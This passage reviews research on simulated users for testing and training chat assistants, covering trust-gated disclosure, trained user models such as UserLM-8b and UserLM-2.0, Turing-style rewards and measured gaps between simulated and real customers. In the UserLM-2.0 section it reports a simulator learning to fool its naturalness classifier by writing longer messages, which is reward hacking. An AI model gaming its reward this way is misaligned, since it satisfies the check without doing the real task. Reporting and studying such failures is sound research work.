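People often put in less effort after a bad answer, as participants in Sharma and colleagues' interviews described. A simulator can copy this by making what the user reveals depend on how well the assistant behaves. The most detailed versions come from counselling and emotional support. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) gives each hidden fact an opening condition and a trust threshold. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate, stays level when they are neutral and falls when they are dismissive.

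*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out a full set of rules for testing companion chatbots. Its simulated user supplies the conversations for *CompanionBench* (2026), which avoids a fixed timetable so that the conversation develops differently with a good chatbot and a bad one. The user has a list of things they might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Access depends on five ordered gates: opening (0), asked or natural (1), felt heard (2), felt safe (3) and earned deep trust (4). Gates 0 and 1 allow surface facts, gates 2 and 3 allow feelings, and gate 4 allows everything.

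After each chatbot message, a classifier decides what the message did, and the program updates the level:

| The chatbot's message | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Accurately reflects the user's feeling | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Keeps this up over at least two exchanges | Rises to 3, but only from 2 |
| Also stays with a painful disclosure without avoiding it or lecturing | Rises to 4, but only from 3 |
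| Continues well, or rushes into advice | Stays the same |
| Is bland | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Judges, lectures or touches a sore point | Falls by one |

If a chatbot reflects a feeling, continues to do so and then lectures, the user moves from level 0 to 2, then to 3, then back to 2. Reaching a level allows the user to share something, but the user may still keep quiet. Oddly, a bland reply at level 4 drops the user to 1, while a lecture drops them only to 3. Liu and colleagues chose the bland-reply rule without support from theory or data. They replayed 999 real conversations under other versions of the rule, and their main finding about the timing of disclosure held unless bland replies had no effect.

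The mechanism affected how the chatbots ranked. Liu and colleagues trained one version of the simulator without the labels that tie each item to its gate. It moved chatbots by up to three places in a ranking of 12 compared with the version trained on the labels, although no chatbot's score changed detectably. Rerunning their reference simulator with a different random seed moved chatbots by at most one place, but they did only one rerun, so the noise could be larger. When they prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user instead, chatbots moved by at most two places, but all 12 scores rose, by 0.521 points on average, which the ranking alone wouldn't show.

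Evidence that real people reveal information this way is mixed. In the real conversations, users tended to share deep material after a gate had opened, but the gates didn't predict how much they eventually shared. Five raters from the project team also struggled with the categories. Their majority choice matched the original label for only 35% of the deepest items, when guessing would give 33%.

The same mechanism could track patience instead of trust for a phone customer, who doesn't keep quiet about roaming out of distrust. The patience level would start in the middle, fall when the assistant repeats a question or sends a long message, and rise when it offers something useful. At the lowest level, the customer would answer only yes-or-no questions, and one more mistake by the assistant would end the chat. Liu and colleagues think their components would work outside companionship, but they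 offer only untested designs for other fields.

A designer can check how much a simulated user reveals by counting how many facts in a conversation came from the user and how many from the assistant. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses a model to attribute each key piece of information to one or the other, then compares the user-to-assistant odds in simulated and real conversations. If real users supply half of the information, the odds are 1. If simulated users supply 80%, the odds are 4, and the simulated users are still too forthcoming, even if their messages are short.

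## User models trained on real people's messages

All the simulators described so far need someone to write their rules. A designer decides, for example, that the customer answers only direct questions or leaves after two mistakes, and a language model plays that customer. The alternative is to train a model on chat logs, so that it learns from real users how they phrase things, what they leave for later and when they stop. Researchers call this a user language model.

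### Reversing the training target

A chatbot learns from conversations by predicting the assistant's next message. To build UserLM-8b, Naous and colleagues took logs of the same kind and trained a model to predict the *user's* next message. Suppose a log contains a phone customer who wrote three messages. It gives four training examples:

1. From a summary of the customer's goal, predict "need a cheaper phone plan".
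2. From the summary, that message and the assistant's reply, predict "under 30".
3. From the summary and everything up to the assistant's next reply, predict "no contract".
4. From the summary and the whole conversation, predict a special marker that means the user has left.

A conversation with K user messages gives K + 1 training examples. The last one teaches the user model to end the conversation without saying goodbye, as most people do.

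GPT-4o read each conversation and wrote the goal summary, with instructions to leave out the details. If a user asked whether an allergy drug causes weight gain and then how much weight they could lose by giving up sugar, the summary would mention weight loss and the effects of certain drugs but not sugar, so the user model would have to invent that detail.

The logs came from WildChat. Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicates, including one template that appeared in 81,196 conversations, and kept 343,951 conversations for training. They put all of a person's conversations in either the training set or a test set, so the model couldn't score well by memorising someone's habits.

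Their basic measure is perplexity, which shows how surprised a model is by text that real people wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ))

N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gave to each one. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. On 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a separate collection of people's chats with language models, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 and an ordinary assistant model of the same size had 36.3. Without the goal summary, UserLM-8b's perplexity doubled to 14.9, so the model uses the summary.

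### How UserLM-8b compares with a prompted GPT-4o

Naous and colleagues also tested specific habits. Their prompt for GPT-4o already described users as lazy typists and instructed the model to spread information over several messages, so the comparison is with a reasonably careful prompt.

| Test (%) | Prompted GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
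| Overlap with the wording of the goal summary | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Stopping where the real user stopped (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the role of the user | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Sticking to the original goal | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The F1 score is low if a simulator stops too early or too late. GPT-4o almost never stopped. In the role test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 61% of the time.

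The goal test is less useful for simulating low-effort users. The simulated user asks a question, such as who sang a certain song, and the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests another topic. The simulator passes if it repeats its question. No real people took this test, and some would surely have typed "ok" or closed the window. UserLM-8b's score of 94.7% shows that it stays on task, but it may also persist longer than a satisficing customer would.

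### Why GPT-4o did worse with the trained user

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, with ten conversations per task. GPT-4o solved 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They conclude that assistants struggle with more realistic users.

Much of the fall in the assistant's score when UserLM-8b replaced the prompted user may come from facts the simulated user never gave. The score fell from 0.85 to 0.46 on maths tasks, but only from 0.70 to 0.63 on programming tasks. These scores imply that about 20 of the 65 tasks were maths, and that they account for roughly 70% of the overall fall. Every fact in a maths problem is needed to solve it, and UserLM-8b conveyed 76.5% of those facts, compared with 97.1% for the prompted user.

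That average could put a low ceiling on the score. If the incomplete conversations contained half of the facts on average, only 53% of conversations would be complete. An assistant that never guessed couldn't score above that, and GPT-4o's 46% would be close to the best possible without guessing. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published the actual split.

On programming tasks, the two simulators conveyed about the same share of the facts (79.1% and 76.6%), so the seven-point fall there is a better estimate of how much indirect wording and uneven pacing lowered the assistant's performance. The comparison is still imperfect, because UserLM-8b added its own demands, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, in 45.5% of programming conversations, while the prompted user did so in 1.1%. In the phone-plan test, a customer who invented a fifth requirement could make Traveller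 the wrong answer.

Naous and colleagues also restricted UserLM-8b's output in the tests because, without restrictions, it repeated itself and often revealed the whole problem in one long message. They discarded any message over 25 words or under three, blocked three common opening words and stopped the model from ending the conversation. The simulated users were brief partly because of the length limit. The three-word minimum would rule out "ok", "fine" and "no contract", although Naous and colleagues say such short messages were rare.

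### UserLM-2.0

The successor, by Gul and colleagues, addresses the missing facts. They first trained a model on user messages, as before, and then used reinforcement learning. The model plays out whole conversations, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator repeats itself word for word, copies its instructions or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the simulator conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier labels the messages as written by a real person. Termination is +0.2 for leaving once everything is said, −0.2 for leaving early and 0 for never leaving.

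A simulated customer who conveys three of four facts, passes as human and then leaves scores 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. One who conveys all four in stiff prose that doesn't pass as human scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2, and one who does everything right scores 2.2.

The simulator gets only a vague goal, while a judge model scores coverage against a more detailed list. This stops the simulator from getting a full score by paraphrasing its instructions. Gul and colleagues retrained the classifier every 25 steps because, when they trained it only once, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages in fewer turns.

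They compared the result with real WildChat users and other simulators on 2,000 goals.

| Measure | Real users | UserLM-2.0 | UserLM-8b | Prompted GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the goal conveyed | 96.0% | 88.0% | 64.2% | 79.7% |
| Parts of the goal the user repeated | 38.8% | 39.0% | 35.1% | 52.4% |
| Messages that only repeated earlier information | 33.3% | 33.0% | 24.0% | 45.1% |
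| Empty turns, with nothing from the goal | 6.9% | 4.3% | 31.2% | 3.6% |
| Median words per part of the goal | 34 | 59 | 204 | 83 |
| Valid conversations | 80.2% | 46.2% | 13.0% | 6.7% |

UserLM-2.0 repeats itself about as often as people do and, unlike UserLM-8b, stays on topic. It still uses about 74% more words than real users to convey the same part of a goal. Reinforcement learning didn't reduce the word count, which was 54 before it and 59 after.

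UserLM-2.0 also came closest to real users in how much of the goal it conveyed in the first message. Real users conveyed 56%, compared with 70–77% for two prompted assistants. But 56% is a lot for a low-effort customer. In the phone plan example, "Need a cheaper phone plan" conveys none of the four facts, so even a perfect copy of the average WildChat user would be easier to help than that customer.

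A conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, conveys at least 80% of the goal and gets past at least one of three detectors. On average, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, but the rate fell from 91% for goals with one part to 32% for four parts and 13% for seven. Real users stayed between 68% and 90%. A tester with a four-part goal like the phone plan would have to discard about two in three conversations.

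The naturalness result is also weaker than the pass rate suggests. The pass rate rose from 68.2% to 71.8% during reinforcement learning, but two of the three detectors became better at spotting the simulator. The average human-likeness score from a detector trained on the simulator's output fell from 25.3 to 9.4, while real users scored 96.4. Only the commercial detector, Pangram, gave the simulator a higher score after training.

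The termination rule is the main problem for low-effort users. The customer who says "ok" to Basic and leaves without mentioning roaming loses points for coverage and again for leaving early. Penalizing early exits is sensible when an unfinished conversation is a simulator error, but it trains the user model not to leave early, which a low-effort test needs it to do.

### Rewarding messages that pass as human

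Another way to reward realism is to have a language model try to tell simulated messages from real ones, as in the Turing test. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simulator to write a particular person's next message, given some of that person's earlier conversations and a short description drawn from them. A much larger model then compares the simulated message with the real one and gives a score s from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated message is clearly the human one).

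reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, which means the judge can't tell which is human, earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues set this cap because in early experiments the simulator had learned to look more human to the judge than the actual human did. They also penalised messages much longer or shorter than the real one, which matters for terse users.

They then showed 360 people pairs of messages and asked which one the real user had written. If people couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the simulator's message 50% of the time.

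| Training | Chat | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| On real messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Plus a reward for saying the same thing as the user | 50% | 52% |
| Plus the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, the simulator reached the ideal with the Turing reward, but the simpler similarity reward did just as well. On chat, training on real messages had already reached the ideal, and adding the Turing reward led people to judge the simulator more human than real users. Wang and colleagues treat this higher score as a success, but such a simulator has probably learned what judges expect humans to sound like, and real users are often duller and less coherent than that.

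Gul and colleagues also tried judge models, but two versions of a judge-based reward lowered the share of conversations that passed as natural from 42.0% with no naturalness reward to 14.0% and 24.5%. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues used a far larger judge, showed it the person's history and scored single messages. Gul and colleagues' judge scored whole conversations and identified the real one only 71% of the time on its examples. Gul and colleagues also measured success with trained detectors, which pick up patterns that people miss.

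### Choosing a kind of user without fixing the outcome

Testers usually want a particular kind of user rather than an average one. A common method is to label each logged conversation, for instance "gives up early", and train the simulator to write messages that fit the label. The tester then chooses which label to simulate. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this biases the simulator when the labels are based on the whole conversation, because they then partly describe the assistant.

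Suppose the logs come from a phone assistant that asks three questions at once, and many customers leave. A simulator trained on the label "gives up early" learns to leave regardless of how many questions the assistant asks. It will also leave a new assistant that asks one question at a time, so the test will not show the improvement.

In an example from Tennenholtz and colleagues, an old shopping assistant recommends item A half the time and item B the other half. Shoppers buy A 80% of the time when it is recommended and B 20% of the time, so half of them buy something. A simulator trained on the labels "bought" and "didn't buy" reproduces that 50%. A new assistant that always recommends A should sell to 80% of shoppers, but the simulation still shows 50%.

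The error also grows with the length of the conversation. For each simulated conversation, one can calculate how much more or less likely real users with the same label would be to write those messages. This ratio is always 1 for a correct simulator. It is the product of one ratio for each turn. If every turn's ratio has a variance of at least η, then for a whole conversation of T turns:

variance ≥ (1 + η)^T − 1

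With η = 0.125, the variance is at least 0.125 after one turn and about 1.03 after six. Averages over such conversations become less reliable with each turn, even if the messages are fluent.

They propose three remedies:

- Use only traits that were fixed before the conversation, such as how much the user knows about the product.
- Have the simulator predict the user's current state, such as mood or mental effort, before each message, from the conversation so far.
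- Give the simulator a description of the assistant it will talk to.

On WildChat, predicting the state turn by turn made conversation length more realistic but improved little else. Real users wrote 4.31 messages per conversation, compared with 7.37 for a simulator trained on whole-conversation summaries and 4.78 for the turn-by-turn version. Real users refined their requests step by step in 48.4% of conversations, compared with 28.7% and 30.2% for the two simulators, respectively. The turn-by-turn simulator also wrote highly detailed requests almost twice as often as real users did.

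Combining the last two remedies worked much better in a shoe-shopping test with assistants not used in its training. With a very terse assistant, real shoppers averaged 11.7 words per message, the standard simulator averaged 25.4, and the combined version averaged 11.8.

The most useful experiment for low-effort testing gives the simulated shopper a starting mood and a profile that controls how it changes. In the "low-patience" profile, patience drops quickly when the assistant misunderstands or rambles. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the shopper became frustrated.

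| Assistant | Real shoppers | Simulator with the label "ends frustrated" | Average profile | Low-patience profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4 | 77.4 | 14.8 | 38.6 |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1 | 78.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9 | 75.6 | 16.6 | 32.4 |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9 | 75.2 | 11.0 | 14.6 |

The outcome label produces frustration regardless of the assistant. The low-patience profile separates good assistants from bad ones, but it's less clear whether it does so for the right reasons. If the profile punished rambling, the rambling assistant should have been among the worst, yet the simulated impatient shoppers tolerated it far better than the terse matchmaker. The real shoppers weren't selected for impatience, so the last column can't be checked against real behavior. A low-effort customer might also leave without feeling frustrated.

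### Whether trained users make better assistants for real people

Simulated users can also help train assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compares copies of the same small assistant trained by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One copy trained with a model prompted to role-play a user, and another with a version of that model trained on WildChat users' messages.

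They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate of the assistant named first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with the trained user vs no practice | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Practised with the trained user vs practised with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
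| Practised with the role-player vs no practice | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 but gave no detectable benefit with real people. The same assistant scored 72.9 with the trained user model. An assistant trained with that user model scored 82.5 with it and 88.7 with the role-player. Its improvement carried over to unfamiliar users, while the first assistant's improvement was mostly limited to the role-player.

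The researchers also tried to make the role-player more realistic by starting from real first messages or giving it random personas, including the impatient one. Models judged the resulting assistants on 1,024 real conversations. The assistant trained with the persona role-player beat the untrained assistant 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the one trained with the plain role-player and 68.4% for the one trained with the trained user. Using a larger model for the trained user produced a better assistant, but using one for the role-player didn't reliably help.

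This is the best evidence that learning from real messages matters to real people, but it is narrow. The assistants were small, the human study included only writing tasks, and its participants never tried the assistants trained with improved role-players. In the test with judge models, the advantage was largest in creative writing and disappeared in maths and coding. The participants were also hardly low-effort users, since they had to stay for five turns and explain every choice. Finally, simulated users that are good for training aren't necessarily good for testing. An assistant can learn from one that sometimes forgets a requirement, but it can't fairly be marked down in a test with that user.

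### Getting low effort on demand

A user model trained on real people's messages reproduces the mix of effort in those messages, so a tester who runs it many times gets only a few terse users. That mix is useful for estimating how well an assistant will do overall, but it's an inefficient way to find out how the assistant handles the tersest 10% of users.

Filtering a simulator's output after it is generated works only for simple traits. Naous and colleagues kept messages under 25 words by discarding longer ones and trying again. But when Tennenholtz and colleagues generated 512 conversations and chose the one that best fitted a full persona, it scored only 0.34 for fit on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for a model trained to follow personas. Alternatives include the low-patience profile and giving Wang and colleagues' simulator the history of someone who writes very little, though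 they haven't tested it on such people separately.

A deeper problem is that logs contain only what people typed. If a phone customer needed roaming, never mentioned it and accepted the Basic plan, a summary would describe someone who wanted a cheaper plan and got one. A model trained on this example learns that satisfied customers say little. It can't learn to have a need and not mention it, so a designer still has to write the hidden goal and track what the simulated user has revealed. Because Gul and colleagues wanted to simulate longer exchanges, they also removed every conversation with a single user message, which excluded the users who left soonest.

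What counts as an average user depends on the choice of logs. WildChat overrepresents the tasks of heavy users and contains a lot of pasted text. In Tennenholtz and colleagues' data, WildChat users averaged 113 words per message, while shoppers averaged about 10. The WildChat conversations used in the practice-partner experiment date from April 2023 to May 2024, when people were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users may put in less effort as assistants get better at guessing what they mean.

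A phone company could avoid most of this by training on its own customers' chats. Naous and colleagues suggest starting from a general user model, which should reduce the data needed. But Gul and colleagues warn that a model trained directly on user data may repeat private information, and customer-service chats often contain names, addresses and account numbers.

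## How closely simulated users match real ones

A simulated user can resemble a real one in three ways. Its messages can have the same length, spelling and politeness. It can behave the same way, revealing the same facts at the same points, objecting to the same things and leaving at the same moments. Finally, assistants can get the same test scores with simulated users as with real ones.

A simulated user can write like a real one without behaving like one. The customer who opens with "under 30, 20gb, no contract, roaming" uses realistic wording but unrealistically lists every requirement at once. Another simulated customer could write stiff full sentences but mention roaming only when asked, and assistants would probably score about the same with it as with real people.

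A simulator can rank assistants correctly and still get their success rates wrong. Suppose three assistants succeed with 40%, 50% and 60% of real customers, and with 60%, 70% and 80% of simulated ones. The simulated scores are enough to choose the best assistant, but a company that used them to forecast its success rate would expect 80% and get 60%.

### People in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares how 451 American adults and 31 language models played the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout. Three separate groups of people covered the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how closely people match each other.

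They compared behaviour on four dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples of what it counts |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Words per message, messages of three words or fewer, polite words, dashes |
| Information pattern | Length of the first message, share of the customer's words in the first two messages, order numbers and other identifiers per message |
| Clarification | Words showing doubt or certainty, questions, pushback |
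| Error reaction | Emotional or accusatory words, changes of approach |

Each count gets a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. A dimension's score is the average of its counts.

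The paper's overall measure, the User-Sim Index, averages the four dimensions with two more scores. One compares the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers, after grouping tasks by difficulty, and the other compares their ratings of the assistant. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The widest gap was in style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4.

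A simulator can write unlike a person and still produce roughly the right success rates for the assistant. GPT-4o had one of the worst style scores, 31.5, but of the 16 simulators in the main results, it came closest to reproducing the assistant's success rates with people. The average gap was 9.6 points across difficulty groups, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people.

Most simulators inflated the assistant's success rate, which was 63.6% with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. One of the paper's sample conversations shows how this happens. The assistant asked a person returning an air purifier for a name, ZIP code and order number, and the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When asked later which order it was, the person typed "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, opened with "Sure!", gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and explained that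 it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

The four models trained specifically to imitate people instead lowered the assistant's success rate below 63.6%. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realism. UserLM-8b, for example, averaged 4.8 identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

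The error-reaction dimension is the weakest of the four because it counts emotional words in every message, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake. It therefore can't show whether an error caused a customer's annoyance.

### A prompt that fixed some habits and worsened others

The researchers then used their findings to write a persona prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, sound unsure, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried it on 50 tasks.

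| Measure | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages showing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Average gap in the assistant's success rate | – | 18 points | 29 points |
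| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulated users' politeness and disclosure more realistic, and these are the habits that most need to change to simulate a low-effort user. The model overdid the instruction to sound unsure, and the instruction to show frustration had no visible effect.

The fall in the index looks worse than it is, because the formula lowers the score sharply for small differences in rare behaviours. Emotional messages fell by only 0.6 percentage points, but that alone lowers the emotion score from 100 to 70. The wider gap in success rates is harder to dismiss, although 50 tasks is a small sample. The researchers say the experiment doesn't prove that prompting can't work. The experiment still shows why designers should recheck everything else after making a persona terse.

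### A thousand chatbot conversations

Chatbot users bring their own tasks, so they may behave differently from people acting out a scenario. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a similar public collection, covering 16 subjects from cybersecurity to songwriting. Their framework, realsim, summarises the task in each conversation, has a simulated user bring the same task to GPT-4o-mini, and compares the simulated conversations with the real ones.

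It covers eight dimensions. Three concern how the messages are written: their length, their vocabulary and readability, and their errors. Two are what users ask for and what feedback they give. The other three are users' emotions, their knowledge and the personal details they mention.

Each prompted model played users in two versions, one described only as "a human user" and one with a persona that suited the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic asking about diabetes. The gaps in the table measure how far the simulated users' mix of feedback or personal details is from real users' mix, where 0 is a perfect match.

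| User | Words per conversation | Gap in feedback | Gap in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, plain | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, plain | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

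Adding a persona made all three prompted models wordier and less like real users in what they said about themselves. Models tend to repeat the life story they are given, so a persona for a low-effort customer should describe how the person answers and leave out most of the biography. The prompted users also praised the assistant far more than real users did, so a test with them would rarely show how an assistant handles a complaint.

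UserLM-8b came closest overall, despite its poor result on τ-bench. Liu and colleagues expected it to do well here because it learned from WildChat, the source of some of their conversations. It also had only a one-line task to follow, whereas on τ-bench it had to keep track of a customer's order numbers, conditions and backup preferences.

Simulated users matched real ones less closely on general health than on job applications and brand names. The researchers had a model list what each user seemed to know and not know, then compared the lists for real and simulated conversations. On health, real users' messages showed richer and more specific knowledge. Patients bring a medical history that a one-line task summary leaves out. A simulated patient needs those facts in its hidden goal. Without them, its answers will be vague even if the assistant asks good questions.

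### Disagreeing with the assistant

The "easy mode" found in the shop and airline tests suggests that simulated users object too little, but some object too much on matters of fact. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in WildChat conversations where the user had stated a position and the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed it. Another model then judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back by doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant had said.

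| User | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them as when it agreed. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator in the study, pushed back equally often in both cases. Its rate depended instead on whether a judge model considered the assistant's challenge correct. After challenges judged correct, Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time and real users 19.3%. After challenges judged mistaken, the rates were 48.8% for Luna and 23.8% for real users.

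Luna disputed positions it was supposed to hold. One real user had argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

Simulated users may acquiesce to an assistant's mistakes less often than real users do. Suppose the phone customer says they need roaming to use the phone in Spain, and the assistant wrongly replies that any plan will do. If real customers behave like WildChat users, about three in four of those who reply won't object. A simulated customer who knows how roaming works may correct the assistant, and the test will then miss a mistake that would have cost real customers money.

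The exact rates are uncertain. Huang selected unusually clear challenges, and in a random sample of 50 challenges only 8–10% of real users pushed back. The judge also missed about half of the disagreements in a public dataset, and some of the real replies it missed were terse. The Claude models played users in only 200 conversations. Still, the simulators differ enough that a tester should check this behaviour in whichever model plays the user. Every simulator except Haiku 4.5 pushed back more than people did, though Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 changed their behaviour with the assistant's stance about as much as people do.

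These results are compatible with the finding that simulated customers are too agreeable. Simulated users are polite about slow or clumsy service in a shop test but correct errors in a factual discussion, whereas real people often complain about the service and let factual errors pass.

Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations didn't help. It pushed back less often overall, but still didn't distinguish between challenges and endorsements. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored that distinction. Most of the improvement came from Luna no longer correcting its own side's claims, while it kept disputing the assistant's mistaken challenges about as often as before.

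### Customers who say no

In all the shop and airline tests, the customer wants to complete the task because the instructions say so. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied customers who could decide for themselves, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of these customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The customer paid in 793 of the conversations.

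At three points in a conversation, a model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). In one case, the real customer, a parent, wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked "How much?"

| Customers | Stage of the message | Real | Simulated |
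|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't buy | Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Didn't buy | Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Bought | Resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Bought | Considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

On average, simulated messages were 0.40 steps too keen for customers who never bought and 0.09 steps too keen for those who did. Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. After that change, simulated non-buyers were 0.10 steps too keen, but simulated buyers were 0.19 steps too reluctant. The difference between the two groups' errors barely fell, from 0.30 to 0.29, and Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem.

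That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Suppose ten parents have had identical conversations so far. Five now write "no need" and never pay, and five ask the price and pay. A perfect simulator sees only the conversation, so it would refuse half the time and ask the price half the time. This matches the ten parents as a whole, but the simulator would look too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. Some mismatch with each group is unavoidable because the next message is a clue to who will buy. The errors left after Chen's prompt, one slightly too keen and one slightly too reluctant, look much like this.

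The result for sales pitches doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on who eventually bought. After a pitch, 45.3% of real customers seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After neutral questions, the figures were almost the same (3.5% and 4.7%). A sales agent trained on simulated customers like these would learn to push harder than real customers tolerate.

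### Leaving too late and leaving too early

Chen's study compares messages only at points where the real customer replied. It leaves out the moments when real customers went silent, so despite its title, it can't show how often simulated customers leave the conversation.

Other simulated users leave much too soon. In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 705 sessions in which people discussed a competition maths problem or a professional question with an AI assistant, and compared them with sessions with four simulated learners. Three were prompted models, and the fourth, KNOWSIM, also keeps a record of what the learner has understood. The table shows how many turns the conversations lasted. For the prompted learners, another model judged where the conversation had naturally finished.

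| Learner | Maths | Professional questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Short prompt | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Prompt with a reasoning step | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Prompt with reasoning and a user profile | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| KNOWSIM | 9.1 | 7.3 |

In maths, the two simplest simulated learners quickly said they were satisfied. Their prompts told them to finish once they understood the solution, and a language model can follow most solutions after one explanation, even when it is playing a novice. The professional questions had no such clear stopping point, and the same learners continued for about as long as real people did.

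A simulated user's cooperativeness can make it leave too early in one test and stay too long in another. When a conversation has a clear finish, the simulated user thanks the assistant and leaves. A sales chat ends only when the user buys or loses interest, so the simulated user stays interested. Neither conversation ends because the user is fed up. Testers should therefore read the endings of simulated conversations even when the lengths are about right.

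KNOWSIM uses a rule, rather than the model's own judgement, to decide when the simulated learner leaves. It breaks a topic into concepts that depend on one another and tracks how well the learner understands each one. The learner leaves after mastering 80% of them, or when at least two of three problems persist over five turns: too much information, no progress, and no teaching. The rule can produce a learner who gives up, which the short prompts rarely did in maths. But that learner gives up because of confusion, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that frustration and boredom are largely missing.

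### Whether assistants get the same scores

*Lost in Simulation* compared GPT-4o's scores as an assistant with simulated and human customers. The researchers ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with a simulated customer, grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the assistant succeeded, and chose three from each level. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in those tasks.

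The assistant's success rate on these 18 tasks is 50% with simulated customers, by design, and was 45.2% with American participants. The gap is only about five points because larger errors partly cancel out. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The average error across the six levels of simulated success was 15.1 points.

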